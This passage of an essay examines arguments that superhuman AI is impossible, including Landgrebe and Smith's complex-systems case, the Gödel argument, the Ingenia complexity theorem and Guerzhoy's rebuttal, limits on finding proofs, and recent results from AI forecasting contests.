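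Simon draws a related distinction between modelling a particular system and modelling a type of system, which also answers the Niagara example. Nobody can reproduce Niagara Falls exactly as it was ten minutes ago, but people can build other waterfalls. Simon's own example is hurricanes. Perhaps no model can predict to the minute when a particular hurricane will reach land, yet scientists can build models that behave as hurricanes generally do. If minds are complex systems, it may be impossible to copy a particular person exactly. That would be a problem for anyone who hopes to live forever as software, but an engineer who wants an intelligent machine only needs to build a system with human-level intelligence, which may not have to be as complex as a human.

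Landgrebe and Smith deny that they are asking for perfection. They argue that our mathematics is too weak to model even a foraging parrot that masters a new situation at the first attempt. In their view, engineers can only build what they can model, so even an imperfect artificial parrot is out of reach.

This reply relies heavily on premise 3, and evolution is a counterexample to any general version of it. Evolution produced parrots and people without a model of either, by making small random changes and keeping the ones that worked. Landgrebe and Smith answer that evolution was itself a vast complex process, which nobody can model and therefore nobody can run on a machine. But a search for intelligence doesn't have to repeat the history of life. Every search that people have the resources to run might still fail, but that would be a limit on resources, and non-ergodicity doesn't establish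 it.

Training a neural network is a search of this kind. Developers do not write rules for telling a joke from a threat, because nobody knows what those rules are. To the extent that the network learns the distinction, it does so without anyone having a theory of it. Saba, who finds much of the book convincing, makes the same objection more generally, arguing that people can build systems they cannot model, such as a program that rewrites itself while it runs.

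Landgrebe and Smith could reply that a trained network is a mathematical model, a very long equation with billions of adjustable numbers. That is true, but "model" can mean either a procedure that a computer can follow, which is all a computer ever runs, or a scientific theory that predicts how a system will behave. Scientists lack such theories for brains and economies. The argument therefore works only if engineers need the theory before they can get the procedure, and network training is a method for getting procedures without theories. This does not establish whether the method can reach general ability.

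### Whether complex systems defeat mathematics for ever

Suppose engineers did need a predictive theory of the mind. Premise 4 says they could never have one. Rapaport points out that this could mean either that mathematicians have no method at present for modelling complex systems or that no such method can exist. Landgrebe and Smith need the second claim, but their evidence is mostly for the first. Rapaport collects passages in which they say that no "known" or "existing" mathematics can model such systems.

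Landgrebe and Smith define mathematical impossibility by examples such as Turing's halting problem. Turing proved that no program can tell, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop. He showed that such a program would lead to a contradiction. They have no comparable proof about minds. The comparison with perpetual motion fails because a perpetual-motion machine would break a well-established law of physics, and nobody has named a law that an intelligent machine would break.

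Landgrebe and Smith instead offer a judgement about the future of mathematics. They say that a solution would take discoveries more far-reaching than the invention of calculus, and that great physicists who tried to model complex systems, including Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, concluded that it would never happen. That is a reason for pessimism, but Saba remarks that "never" is a very long time, and physicists can be wrong about what mathematicians will do after their deaths.

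How good a model has to be also depends on its purpose. Landgrebe and Smith object that any approximation of a complex system will drift away from reality exponentially fast. This ruins long-range forecasts. If an error doubles every minute, after an hour it has grown by a factor of about $10^{18}$. But someone who observes the system afresh every minute never lets the error more than double. A sailor can cross a bay without predicting the waves an hour ahead, and a person can converse well without knowing what anyone will say in ten minutes. Simon cites NASA missions that hit one asteroid and collected samples from another as evidence that people who want a good enough approximation can often find one. However, asteroids are much more predictable than conversations, so this example is weak support for his claim.

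The same issue arises with safety. According to Rapaport, Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to have reliability that only a mathematical proof can provide. Human drivers have never had it. A car that caused fewer serious accidents than people do would drive better than people, even without such a proof.

Premise 5, that the mind is a complex system, is the most plausible of the five, though Simon notes that scientists disagree about how chaotic a healthy brain is. He adds that some of the supposedly special features of complex systems also appear in computers. Training a network, for example, is a non-ergodic process, because the network can get stuck in one region of possible settings and never visit the others. Landgrebe and Smith answer such examples by saying that a program may produce output like that of a complex system without being one. But superhuman AI is defined by its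 performance, so if the output is good enough, it doesn't matter whether the machine is a complex system.

### How people manage

The biggest difficulty for Landgrebe and Smith is that people cope with a complex, non-ergodic world every day. Landgrebe and Smith themselves say that the brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and this is what they mean by intelligence.

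So at least one kind of physical system can do it. Simon turns this into a dilemma about what "coping" means. If coping requires accurate models of complex systems, people don't cope, because nobody can reliably predict a stock market crash. If rough and often mistaken approximations are enough, a machine could cope that way too. In fact, computer models are among the best tools people have for dealing with hurricanes.

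Landgrebe and Smith have agreed that an argument caught in this dilemma would fail, but they deny that it is their argument. They say we can avoid the dilemma if we stop thinking of the brain as a kind of computer, and that the brain handles novelty in some other way.

The brain may work in some other way, but they also hold that it is wholly physical, so this other way must follow the ordinary laws of physics. If a computer couldn't get the same results, then some step in the brain's work must be beyond computation, and they have not identified one. If a computer could, then a suitable program exists, and their argument becomes the claim that nobody will ever find it by design, training or any other kind of search.

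That might still be true, because there are far more possible programs than anyone could try. The argument from computational complexity, which concerns how much computation learning requires, addresses this directly. Landgrebe and Smith do not, because they assume that the only way to find the program is to write down a theory of the mind first. They also criticise the benchmarks that developers cite as evidence of progress, but they accept that bad benchmarks would not prove AGI impossible. Their claim is about what will never happen, and to their credit they have proposed a kind of test that they expect machines to fail.

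### Gödel's theorem

The philosopher J. R. Lucas did try to identify a step that is beyond computation, in an older argument published in 1961. The physicist Roger Penrose developed it in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and later work. The argument rests on a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931.

Gödel's theorem concerns formal systems. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules for deriving further statements, precise enough that a machine could check every step. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. For any consistent formal system $F$ that includes basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence $G$ about whole numbers that amounts to "$F$ cannot prove this sentence". If $F$ proved $G$, it could also prove that it had done so, which contradicts $G$, so $F$ would be inconsistent. A consistent $F$ therefore cannot prove $G$. Since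 that is what $G$ states, $G$ is true.

Lucas and Penrose use this to argue that a human mathematician is not a machine:

1. Suppose that a mathematician is equivalent to a machine. Then some formal system $F$ proves exactly the arithmetical statements that she can establish.
2. If $F$ is consistent, it cannot prove its own sentence $G$.
3. But the mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that $G$ is true.
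4. So she can establish something that $F$ cannot prove, which contradicts the supposition.
5. The same reasoning works for every $F$, so she is not equivalent to any machine.

The standard reply is that step 3 assumes too much. Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if* $F$ is consistent, then $G$ is true. The mathematician can prove this conditional, but so can the machine, since it is provable in $F$. To assert $G$ itself, she has to know that $F$ is consistent. By supposition, $F$ captures all of her mathematical reasoning, so she would have to know that nothing she will ever accept as proved contradicts anything else she accepts.

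People are in no position to know that their own reasoning is consistent. The logician Gottlob Frege spent years building a foundation for arithmetic, and in 1902, when the second volume was about to appear, Bertrand Russell wrote to him that it contained a contradiction. If human reasoning is inconsistent, Gödel's theorem doesn't apply to it. If it is consistent but people can't prove that it is, they have the same limitation as the machine, because Gödel also showed that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. In any case, $F$ would be an enormously long description of a person's mind, and that person might not recognise it as her own.

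The philosopher C. H. Whiteley illustrated the symmetry in 1962 with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone except Lucas can see that it is true and say so, but that doesn't make them cleverer than Lucas. Similarly, a second machine can prove the sentence that the first cannot, though it will have an unprovable sentence of its own.

Penrose gave more elaborate versions that try to avoid the assumption about consistency, but few logicians accept them. Rapaport (2022), in *Will AI Succeed?*, observes that no argument that some part of thinking is uncomputable has won the general acceptance that the proof about the halting problem has. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, assume that intelligent behaviour is computable and include Gödel's theorem in a long list of mathematical limits on AI. They treat the theorem as a limit on how much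 anyone can prove, for instance about whether an AI system is secure.

Even if Lucas and Penrose were right, it would make little difference to performance. For each machine, there would be some arithmetical truths that a person could establish and the machine could not prove. The obvious examples are the machine's own Gödel sentences, which would be immensely long and which nobody has ever needed except as examples of unprovable truths. A machine that failed on all of them could still be superhuman, because it could be better than every human at medicine, engineering and nearly all of mathematics. It could also believe its Gödel sentence without proof, as people believe most things.

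Penrose also thinks that the mathematician's insight is a sign of a non-computable process in the brain that underlies human understanding in general. If people use such a process in ordinary work, computers could fall short at many tasks. But Gödel's theorem doesn't cover ordinary work, so Penrose would need separate evidence that the process helps people diagnose illnesses or plan projects, and that no computable method does as well.

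Penrose's argument also applies only to computers. If brains use some non-computable physical process, engineers might one day build a device that uses it too. *Artificial General Intelligence, Noncomputability, and Dynamical Systems* starts from Penrose's argument against AGI on ordinary computers and considers what physical machines with a non-computable element would have to be like.

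## The argument from computational complexity

Even if some program would behave as intelligently as a person, finding it might take longer than the universe will last. The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and her colleagues say they have proved something close to this. They accept that human thinking may be ordinary computation, so their argument doesn't depend on Penrose's non-computable process or Landgrebe and Smith's non-ergodic mind. It relies instead on computational complexity theory, the study of how quickly the time or memory needed to solve a problem grows as the problem gets bigger.

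### Problems that outgrow computers

Suppose a dinner host has a list of conditions such as "Ann or Bob must come, or Cem must stay away". She wants to know whether any guest list meets all the conditions. Computer scientists call this type of puzzle satisfiability.

She could try every list. With 20 acquaintances there are about a million lists, which a computer can check in an instant. With 100 there are about $10^{30}$, and a computer that checked a billion lists a second would need about 40 trillion years. A computer a thousand times faster would let her add only ten more people in the same time, because each extra person doubles the number of lists.

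Cleverer methods exist, but computer scientists know of none that avoids this kind of growth on every puzzle. They call a method tractable if the number of steps it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. When $n$ is 100, $n^3$ is only a million, while $2^n$ is about $10^{30}$. Satisfiability belongs to NP, a large class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. A problem is NP-hard if a tractable method for it would provide one for every problem in NP. Satisfiability is NP-hard, and most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem has a tractable method.

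This is a claim about the worst case, that no method is fast on *every* puzzle. Some puzzles are easy. Suppose each condition mentions at most two people, as in "Ann or Bob must come". If Ann stays away, Bob has to come, which may force a decision about somebody else. The host can guess whether Ann comes and follow the consequences. If they lead to a contradiction, she tries the opposite guess. If they don't, she can keep the guess and move on to someone she hasn't decided on yet. She never has to undo an earlier decision, so the method is fast even with thousands of acquaintances. With three people in a condition, ruling out one still leaves a choice between the other two, and these choices multiply.

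### Dr. Ingenia's task

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who tries to build a human-like AI by having it learn from examples of human behaviour. They give Ingenia advantages that no real engineer has. The examples contain no errors, Ingenia can use any machine learning method that anyone will ever invent, and a suitable program exists. If the task is intractable even under these conditions, they argue, it must be at least as hard for real engineers with messy data from the internet.

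They call the task AI-by-Learning. Ingenia collects samples, each consisting of a situation and something a person did in it, and has to find a program $A$ that satisfies

$$\Pr_{s \sim \mathcal{D}_n}\big[A(s) \in B_s\big] \;\ge\; \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \epsilon(n)$$

where

- $s$ is a situation, described by a string of $n$ zeros and ones
- $\mathcal{D}_n$ is the distribution from which the situations come
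- $A(s)$ is what the program does in situation $s$
- $B$ is the set of all possible behaviours, and $B_s$ contains those that a person might show in situation $s$
- $|B_s|/|B|$ is the proportion of behaviours that are human-like, and therefore the success rate of a random guess
- $\epsilon(n)$ is the margin by which the program has to beat random guessing.

The program can be at most $K$ bits long, where $K$ represents the memory Ingenia has available. Ingenia's method only has to succeed with some probability $\delta(n)$. Both $\delta(n)$ and $\epsilon(n)$ can be tiny, as long as they shrink no faster than $1/n^d$ for some fixed $d$.

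This is a very low standard. Suppose there are 16 possible behaviours and a person might show any of 4 of them in each situation. Random behaviour then looks human 25% of the time. If $n$ is 100 and the margin is $1/n^2$, Ingenia's program needs to look human only 25.01% of the time.

### How the proof works

The proof is a reduction, which means that it shows how a tractable method for one problem would solve another problem that is already known to be hard. The hard problem here is called Perfect-vs-Chance. It supplies samples of the form $(x, y)$, where $x$ is a string of $n$ bits and $y$ is a single bit, along with a promise that one of two things is true:

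1. Some fast program of at most $k$ bits predicts $y$ from $x$ every time.
2. No program of at most $k$ bits, fast or slow, is right with a probability above $\frac{1}{2} + 1/2^{n^{1-c}}$, where $c$ is a fixed number between 0 and 1.

The task is to tell which case holds. If $n$ is 100 and $c$ is 0.5, the best program in the second case is right at most 50.1% of the time. The gap between the two cases is wide, but the samples don't reveal the perfect program even if there is one. Similarly, an encrypted message looks random to anyone without the key, although a short program that contains the key can read it perfectly. A 2022 result by the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara implies that Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard.

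Now suppose that somebody has a tractable method for AI-by-Learning. Van Rooij and colleagues use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

1. Treat each $x$ as a situation and each $y$ as a behaviour, and set $K$ equal to $k$.
2. Run the learning method many times. Each run produces a program.
3. Test all the programs on fresh samples and keep the best one.
4. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, answer "perfect". Otherwise, answer "chance".

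If a perfect program exists, each run has some chance of finding a program that does better than a coin toss, so with enough runs, one almost certainly will. For example, if each run has a 1% chance, the probability that 500 runs all fail is less than 1%. If no good program exists, no run can find one. Since every step is fast, the whole procedure would solve an NP-hard problem quickly. If that is impossible, so is the learning method. Van Rooij and colleagues call this result the Ingenia theorem.

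The theorem therefore assumes that NP-hard problems have no tractable method, not even one that makes random choices and occasionally gives a wrong answer. Computer scientists widely believed this when the paper appeared but had not proved it. Few would reject the theorem for that reason, and the argument's error is elsewhere.

### Decoys

Van Rooij and colleagues argue that developers who finish an AI system must have used a fast procedure or stopped a slow one early, so their system cannot have solved the learning problem. They conclude that any system anyone builds in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", which seems human in casual tests but not in rigorous ones. They apply the same argument to single abilities such as language and reasoning, which people use in an unlimited range of situations. They also say that engineers can't avoid the problem by building a mind piece by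 piece, because if making the pieces and assembling them were both tractable, the whole task would be too.

They add that a decoy's errors cannot be kept small, and that it will be wrong in exponentially many situations. But exponentially many errors can still be a small fraction of all situations. Strings of 100 bits can describe about $10^{30}$ situations, so a system that made one mistake in a billion would still be wrong in about $10^{21}$ of them. How much this matters to its users depends on how often they encounter those situations.

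A more surprising claim is that existing systems fail to meet even the theorem's low standard of doing slightly better than chance. Language models seem to be a counterexample. In pre-training, the situation is a stretch of text written by a person, and the behaviour is the next word that person wrote. A random guess from a vocabulary of tens of thousands of words would almost never be right, and language models do far better. They also tend to do better when given more of the preceding text, even though this makes the situation longer. Van Rooij and colleagues say that their conclusion covers language on its own, so it would not be enough for them to reply that there is more to human life than writing.

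Two of them, van Rooij and Olivia Guest, have since used the theorem to warn psychologists against replacing the human participants in their experiments with AI. In *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they write that the sun will die out before anyone creates AGI through machine learning. In an earlier draft, they wrote that AI systems "cannot possibly" approximate human cognition in any reliable way, but in the published version they write that AI systems "cannot realistically" do so in a reliable "domain-general" way. They also grant, in a footnote to the draft, that AI may mimic people on well-circumscribed tasks. The narrower claim is more plausible, but harder to test until somebody specifies how many tasks a system must do to count as domain-general.

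They also argue that a system can predict human behaviour without explaining it, just as people had accurate tide tables long before they knew what caused the tides. That is a good reason for psychologists not to treat a language model as a theory of the mind, but it is no reason to doubt that machines could outperform people, because a system can do a task well without explaining how the mind works.

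### Two distributions with the same name

Michael Guerzhoy of the University of Toronto found the flaw in the proof. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, he objects to the step that treats each $x$ as a situation and each $y$ as a behaviour. At that step, $\mathcal{D}$ changes from the distribution of what people do in various situations to any distribution that a fast program could sample from. A method that learns human behaviour well might be useless on the artificial data of Perfect-vs-Chance. In that case it would not solve an NP-hard problem, and there would be no contradiction.

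Van Rooij and colleagues could mean either of two things by AI-by-Learning. In their appendix, they require the learning method to work "regardless of the distribution". The proof is valid for this version, but Ingenia's task is then to learn from examples any rule that a fast program can follow, whether or not the rule has anything to do with people. Guerzhoy points out that computer scientists have known since the 1980s that this is hard. If the method only has to work on human behaviour, the name AI-by-Learning makes sense, but nobody has proved that the task is hard.

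Human behaviour follows patterns. People's chess moves follow the rules of chess, for example, and the scenes they look at have a structure that random dots lack. A learning method can use such patterns if it has a suitable inductive bias, a built-in tendency to favour some patterns over others. Convolutional networks, a type of neural network, are easy to train on photographs because their bias suits photographs. The No Free Lunch theorems imply that no bias is best for every problem, but a proof about human behaviour would have to show that no bias is good enough for that problem.

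Guerzhoy also shows that the proof, if it worked, would apply to tasks that machines can already learn. One is classifying the pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to train and test image classifiers. Since the proof uses no facts about people, someone could replace "human-like AI" with "classifying ImageNet pictures" throughout without changing the mathematics. The proof would then show that learning this task is intractable, yet a neural network learned it in 2012. It would even show that a machine can't learn to tell dark pictures from light ones by their average brightness, which is trivial.

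He compares the mistake to declaring a particular satisfiability puzzle hard because satisfiability in general is NP-hard. The puzzle might be easy, as it is when every condition mentions only two people. Similarly, human behaviour might be one of the easy cases of learning from examples.

The mistake also undermines the idea that Ingenia's task is a simplified version of the real one. Van Rooij and colleagues made the task easier by supplying perfect data, but they may have made it much harder by requiring a method that works on every kind of data. Their result therefore does not establish a minimum difficulty for building human-like AI.

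Guerzhoy's objection is correct and invalidates the proof as it stands. He does not claim to have proved the opposite, though. Human behaviour may still be intractable to learn for some reason nobody has found yet.

### Whether the proof can be repaired

One possible repair to the proof relies on people's ability to follow instructions. Someone with a pencil, paper and the rules of a code can encrypt a message, so human behaviour includes the output of codes, which may be impossible to learn from examples. If people can carry out any procedure, perhaps human behaviour is arbitrary enough for the proof to work.

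Guerzhoy doubts that people can carry out every possible procedure, since they have limited memories and usually need to write down the steps. If the training data include those steps, the procedure may be much easier to learn. If the data leave out both the steps and a secret key, a machine may be unable to predict the encrypted message, but another person would be too. People may also mostly follow known procedures, in which case the training data might contain a program for each one. To repair the proof, someone would have to identify a part of human behaviour that is impossible to learn and explain why failing to learn it matters.

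Any repair also has to allow for children, who learn to behave like human adults in about twenty years from experience much messier than Ingenia's data. If thinking is computation, as van Rooij and colleagues are willing to assume, then a computer could in principle learn the way a child does. They could reply that evolution gives children a head start that engineers don't know how to copy. But Ingenia can use any learning method without having to find it, including one with the same head start. Real engineers would have to find that method or another that works, which might be extremely hard, but the theorem doesn't show how hard.

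### Imitating people and outperforming them

Even if someone repaired the proof, it would apply only to imitating people by learning from human data. Ingenia can use any method, but gets no information except samples of what people do. Real developers also use reinforcement learning, which doesn't depend on human examples. AlphaZero learned chess without using any human games, so a theorem about learning from human games would not have ruled it out.

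The other limit is that a superhuman system doesn't have to be human-like. In the formula, a behaviour counts as a success only if a person might have done it. A machine could therefore fall short of Ingenia's standard because it was better than people, for example by playing brilliant chess moves that no person would ever find.

A superhuman AI would still have to understand people well enough to teach, negotiate and write novels. But human teachers and novelists understand people that well without being able to reproduce the full range of human behaviour, so a machine might too.

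### Whether proofs are too hard to find

Mathematics avoids the problem of imitation, because a proof is valid or invalid no matter how human it looks. The philosophers Dean and Naibo (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, argue that complexity limits what AI can do there. Their argument is roughly this:

1. Finding proofs is a central goal of mathematics, and the theory of computation accurately measures how hard it is.
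2. By that measure, finding proofs is extremely hard.
3. If a problem is that hard, no computer that people can build and use will be able to solve arbitrary cases of it.

They conclude that AI will not make it substantially easier to settle open questions in mathematics.

Theorems support the second premise. If a set of axioms is strong enough for ordinary mathematics, no program can determine for every statement whether it follows from them. Weaker axioms don't help much. Presburger arithmetic covers addition of whole numbers but not multiplication, and a program can decide every statement in it. In 1974, however, Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin showed that any such program needs more than $2^{2^{cn}}$ steps for some statements of length $n$, where $c$ is a positive constant and $n$ is large enough. As $cn$ rises from 3 to 6, that number rises from 256 to about 18 billion billion. Rabin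 concluded at the time that many short statements would be impossible to settle in practice.

Dean and Naibo also argue that AI systems could not escape these limits by doing many calculations at once. Their reason is that any real chip can do only a fixed number in parallel, so parallelism cannot change how running time grows with the size of the problem.

All of this applies to people as well. Dean and Naibo say that finding proofs will stay hard for computers for essentially the same reason it is hard for us. A machine could therefore be better than every living mathematician even if nearly all mathematical statements were too hard for both to prove.

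The theorems are also about the worst case, while mathematicians choose which questions to work on. Dean and Naibo take this objection seriously. They point out that numbers of the form $2^m - 1$ have a special test for primality that is easier than testing numbers in general. The questions that interest mathematicians might be similarly easy, or they might be unusually hard.

In 2024 they wrote that it would be "highly germane" if automated techniques had already resolved a longstanding open question, but that they knew of no high-profile example. They attributed the lesser successes, such as William McCune's computer proof of a conjecture about Boolean algebras, to brute-force search. Their list of high-profile questions included the Riemann hypothesis, which the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved with Claude in November 2026. The proof doesn't refute any theorem about arbitrary statements,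 but it shows that a machine can help settle one of the most famous cases even if finding proofs is intractable in general.

### Hard problems in practice

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern makes a more general reply in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. Some people argue that most problems an intelligent agent faces are NP-hard, so even the best agent can solve only slightly larger cases than its rivals. They conclude that its rewards would be only slightly larger too, and that superhuman AI would make little difference to the world. Gwern thinks nearly every step of this argument is questionable or false.

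The travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of cities, is NP-hard, and in the worst case it quickly becomes infeasible as cities are added. But people have found the shortest route through as many as 85,900 cities, because real instances are not the worst case. They can handle many more cities if the route only has to be close to the shortest. By 2007 they had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible, a difference too small to matter to a delivery company.

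Engineers can often change the problem, too. A warehouse robot may be worse than a person at finding its way around, but its owners can put barcodes on the floor for it to scan to find its position.

Gwern also points out that complexity theory deliberately ignores constant factors, such as how fast a particular computer is. Two agents can need the same number of steps to solve a problem while one of them runs a million times faster. How much the extra speed helps depends on how quickly the number of steps grows with the size of the problem, $n$. If it is proportional to $n^3$, the faster agent can handle problems 100 times as large in the same time. If it doubles with each added guest, as it does when the dinner host tries every list, the faster agent can handle only 20 more guests. So speed is a weak answer for problems where the number of steps does grow exponentially in the cases that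 matter.

But a small advantage can be enough, because the working definition of superhuman AI requires only a reliable margin. Gwern compares Magnus Carlsen's highest chess rating, 2882, with the 3358 of Komodo, a leading chess program in 2016. Under the standard formula, Komodo would score about 94% against Carlsen. Ignoring draws, it would win about 99.8% of five-game matches.

The writer Ramez Naam, one of the people Gwern is answering, applies the complexity argument to AI that designs better AI. Naam says that if the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a new one only 70% as intelligent as itself. Gwern replies that the AI could copy itself, producing a successor 100% as intelligent. He accepts that returns may diminish, but diminishing returns don't show that progress will stop below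 the human level.

Some problems can't be solved with any of these tricks. Designers of codes try to make them hard to break in ordinary cases and not just in the worst case, and a key that is nearly right may be useless. But people can't solve these problems either. If people can do a task, then brains can do it with limited time and energy, so the task can't be intractable in the cases that people handle. The difficulty of such tasks therefore can't keep machines below the human level unless brains have some resource that computers lack. Complexity could still be a barrier if it made the right program too hard to find, so van Rooij and colleagues were right to focus on the difficulty of building an AI.

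### What a sound theorem would need

A theorem of this kind that ruled out superhuman AI would have to meet several requirements:

- **The right target.** It would have to define success as performing better than people, and not as resembling them.
- **The actual tasks.** It would have to show that the work people do is hard to learn, using facts about that work which are not equally true of ImageNet.
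- **Every method.** It would have to cover trial and error, automatic checks, any inductive bias that engineers might build in, and ideas copied from the brain.
- **Actual costs.** A proof that costs eventually explode as $n$ grows does not show that they are unaffordable at the sizes people deal with. The theorem would need numbers that someone could compare with a budget.
- **Room for people.** Evolution and childhood have produced human intelligence, so a proof that implied they couldn't would have to be wrong.

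Gwern sets a requirement similar to the one about costs. He says anyone who wants to derive limits on AI from limits on computing has to trace how computing power affects ability, and how ability affects results across many tasks.

The requirement about actual tasks may be the hardest to meet. Guerzhoy notes that nobody can prove a theorem about the distribution of human behaviour without a rigorous mathematical definition of that distribution. Landgrebe and Smith say that no adequate mathematical model of human behaviour will ever exist. If they are right, it may be impossible to prove that human behaviour is intractable to learn, so one of the two best-known arguments that AGI is impossible may undermine the other. A partial description might still be enough if it covered an ability that most mental work depends on and someone showed that no feasible search could produce that ability in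 a machine.

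## How much room there is above the human level

Even if somebody overcomes all the barriers and builds a machine with the breadth and ability of a capable person, a sceptic can still argue that it will stall at that level or only slightly above it. How plausible that is depends on what "above" means. A machine can be better than a person by thinking faster, by working as many copies at once, or by having better thoughts.

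### Speed, number and quality

Once a human-level program exists, its owners need no new insight to run it on faster chips or to make as many copies as they can buy chips for. AI Impacts quotes figures on speed that go back to Bostrom. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, while a modern chip ticks about two billion times, roughly ten million times as often. Light in an optical cable travels about a million times faster than a nerve signal. But these comparisons of parts are weak evidence about minds, because a brain has tens of billions of neurons working at the same time, and a language model needs an enormous number of ticks to produce one word.

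A better comparison is how long finished work takes. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, the forecaster Robert de Neufville (2026) writes that a language model can do research and analysis in half an hour that would take him a week. If his week has forty working hours, the model is eighty times as fast.

Speed can improve quality if somebody can check the results. Suppose a machine solves a certain kind of problem on only 10% of its attempts, but makes fifty attempts in the time a person needs for one. If the attempts are independent, at least one of the fifty will be correct for about 99.5% of the problems. But the machine's owner needs a reliable way to recognise a correct solution to know which answer to use.

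Copies are less useful than they look, because they tend to make the same mistakes. If $n$ copies each estimate a quantity and the group reports the average, the typical error of that average is

$$\sigma_n = \sigma \sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

where

- $\sigma$ is the typical error of one copy
- $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors of any two copies, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical.

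With a correlation of 0.5, ten copies reduce the error by 26% and a thousand by only 29%. Extra copies still help with divisible work, such as reading a million documents.

Garry Kasparov won a chess game against a worldwide team of thousands of people, who coordinated in an online forum under four chess masters. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of the view that superhuman AI is possible and dangerous, discusses the game in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded. He infers that beating a thousand brains doesn't take a thousand times the brainpower of one. A single player who is a little better than the members of the crowd can do it, presumably because people can exchange thoughts only through slow and clumsy speech.

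Kasparov's advantage was the quality of his thinking, which is harder to get than speed or copies because buying more chips does not automatically provide it. The arguments for a ceiling are mostly about quality. Even if they are right, a human-level machine could still become superhuman at a lot of work through speed and copying alone, though a sceptic might call those mere equipment.

### Room in different tasks

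Tic-tac-toe has no room above the human level. AI Impacts gives everyday examples that come close, such as choosing lunch from a menu, making a booking or writing down a phone number. People already get most of the value these tasks offer, so a machine can do better only by being faster or cheaper.

Chess has plenty of room. The Elo rating system predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings:

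$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{d/400}}$$

where

- $E$ is the weaker player's expected score per game, with a win counting as 1 and a draw as half
- $d$ is the number of points by which the stronger player's rating is higher.

For a gap of 700 points, $10^{d/400}$ is about 56, so the weaker player can expect 1/57 of a point per game, or about 1.7%. That amounts to three or four draws and no wins in a hundred games. Another 400 points would cut the score to 0.2%, a change a human opponent would hardly notice.

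The strongest engines are rated roughly 700 points above the best human, but human ratings come mostly from games against other people, and engine ratings come from games against other engines. An Elo rating only measures a player against others in the same pool of players, so the 1.7% is a rough guide to how a human would do against an engine. The same is true of the earlier comparison between Magnus Carlsen and Komodo.

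The working definition accepts a tie where no better result is possible, so a limit set by the task itself cannot stop a machine from being superhuman, though it can make the achievement less impressive. How often tasks limit machines in this way is an open question, and AI Impacts says it has not seen a careful accounting.

Narayanan and Kapoor think a lot of important work leaves little room to outperform people. In their 2025 essay on AI as normal technology, they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams of them, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They reasoned that chance limits how well anyone can do these tasks, and that skilled people are already close to that limit.

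Some arithmetic shows why this is plausible for forecasting. A common way to score a forecast is to take the square of its error, so lower scores are better. If an event has a true chance $q$ of happening and a forecaster gives it a probability $p$, the expected score is

$$q(1-q) + (p-q)^2$$

No forecaster can reduce the first term, which is 0.21 for an event with a 30% chance. A forecaster who says 40% adds only 0.01, so an error of ten percentage points makes the score less than 5% worse than the best possible.

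However, the "true chance" depends on what the forecaster knows. A candidate might seem to have a 30% chance of winning to newspaper readers but look almost certain to win to someone who has read the early returns from every district. De Neufville says that an agent from Preseen, an AI forecasting company he has been working with, read Amharic election results in documents from Ethiopia's electoral board to answer one question. A forecaster with more information can get below 0.21, but nobody knows how far below.

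### The latest forecasting results

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs regular contests between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs, or bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' average score per question against the professionals since the contests began:

| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
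| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of zero would be a tie. For a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the bots' probability for what happened divided by the professionals' probability for it. If the professionals gave it 60%, a score of −20 means the bots gave it about 49%, and a score of −0.26 means they gave it 59.8%. The summer gap is far too small to show which team was better. If the teams were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time.

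When Wilson ranked everyone individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, though the number of people in the top ten had fallen from nine the season before to six. Adding more bots made the machine team worse. A team of all 274 scored −12.08 because the weaker bots lowered its score.

Another comparison uses superforecasters, people with exceptionally accurate forecasting records. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from them on its benchmark. A system from the company Cassi AI also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction markets, which often require judgement about one-off events.

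The institute last collected forecasts from superforecasters in 2024, so it has to estimate statistically how they would have done on later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving machines with a fixed record of how people performed in the past. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and has a commercial interest in saying so, but the institute also warns that its estimate gets less reliable over time. The Metaculus contests avoid this problem because both teams answer the same new questions, and their results also point to a near-tie.

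A near-tie is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction allows. But *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to their essay, argues that both predictions are already false or soon will be.

That verdict is premature for forecasting until bots are clearly ahead. Persuasion is harder to judge. The AI that beat elite debaters lost its advantage when it had to write at human length and speed, and winning a debate is different from getting people to act against their own interests.

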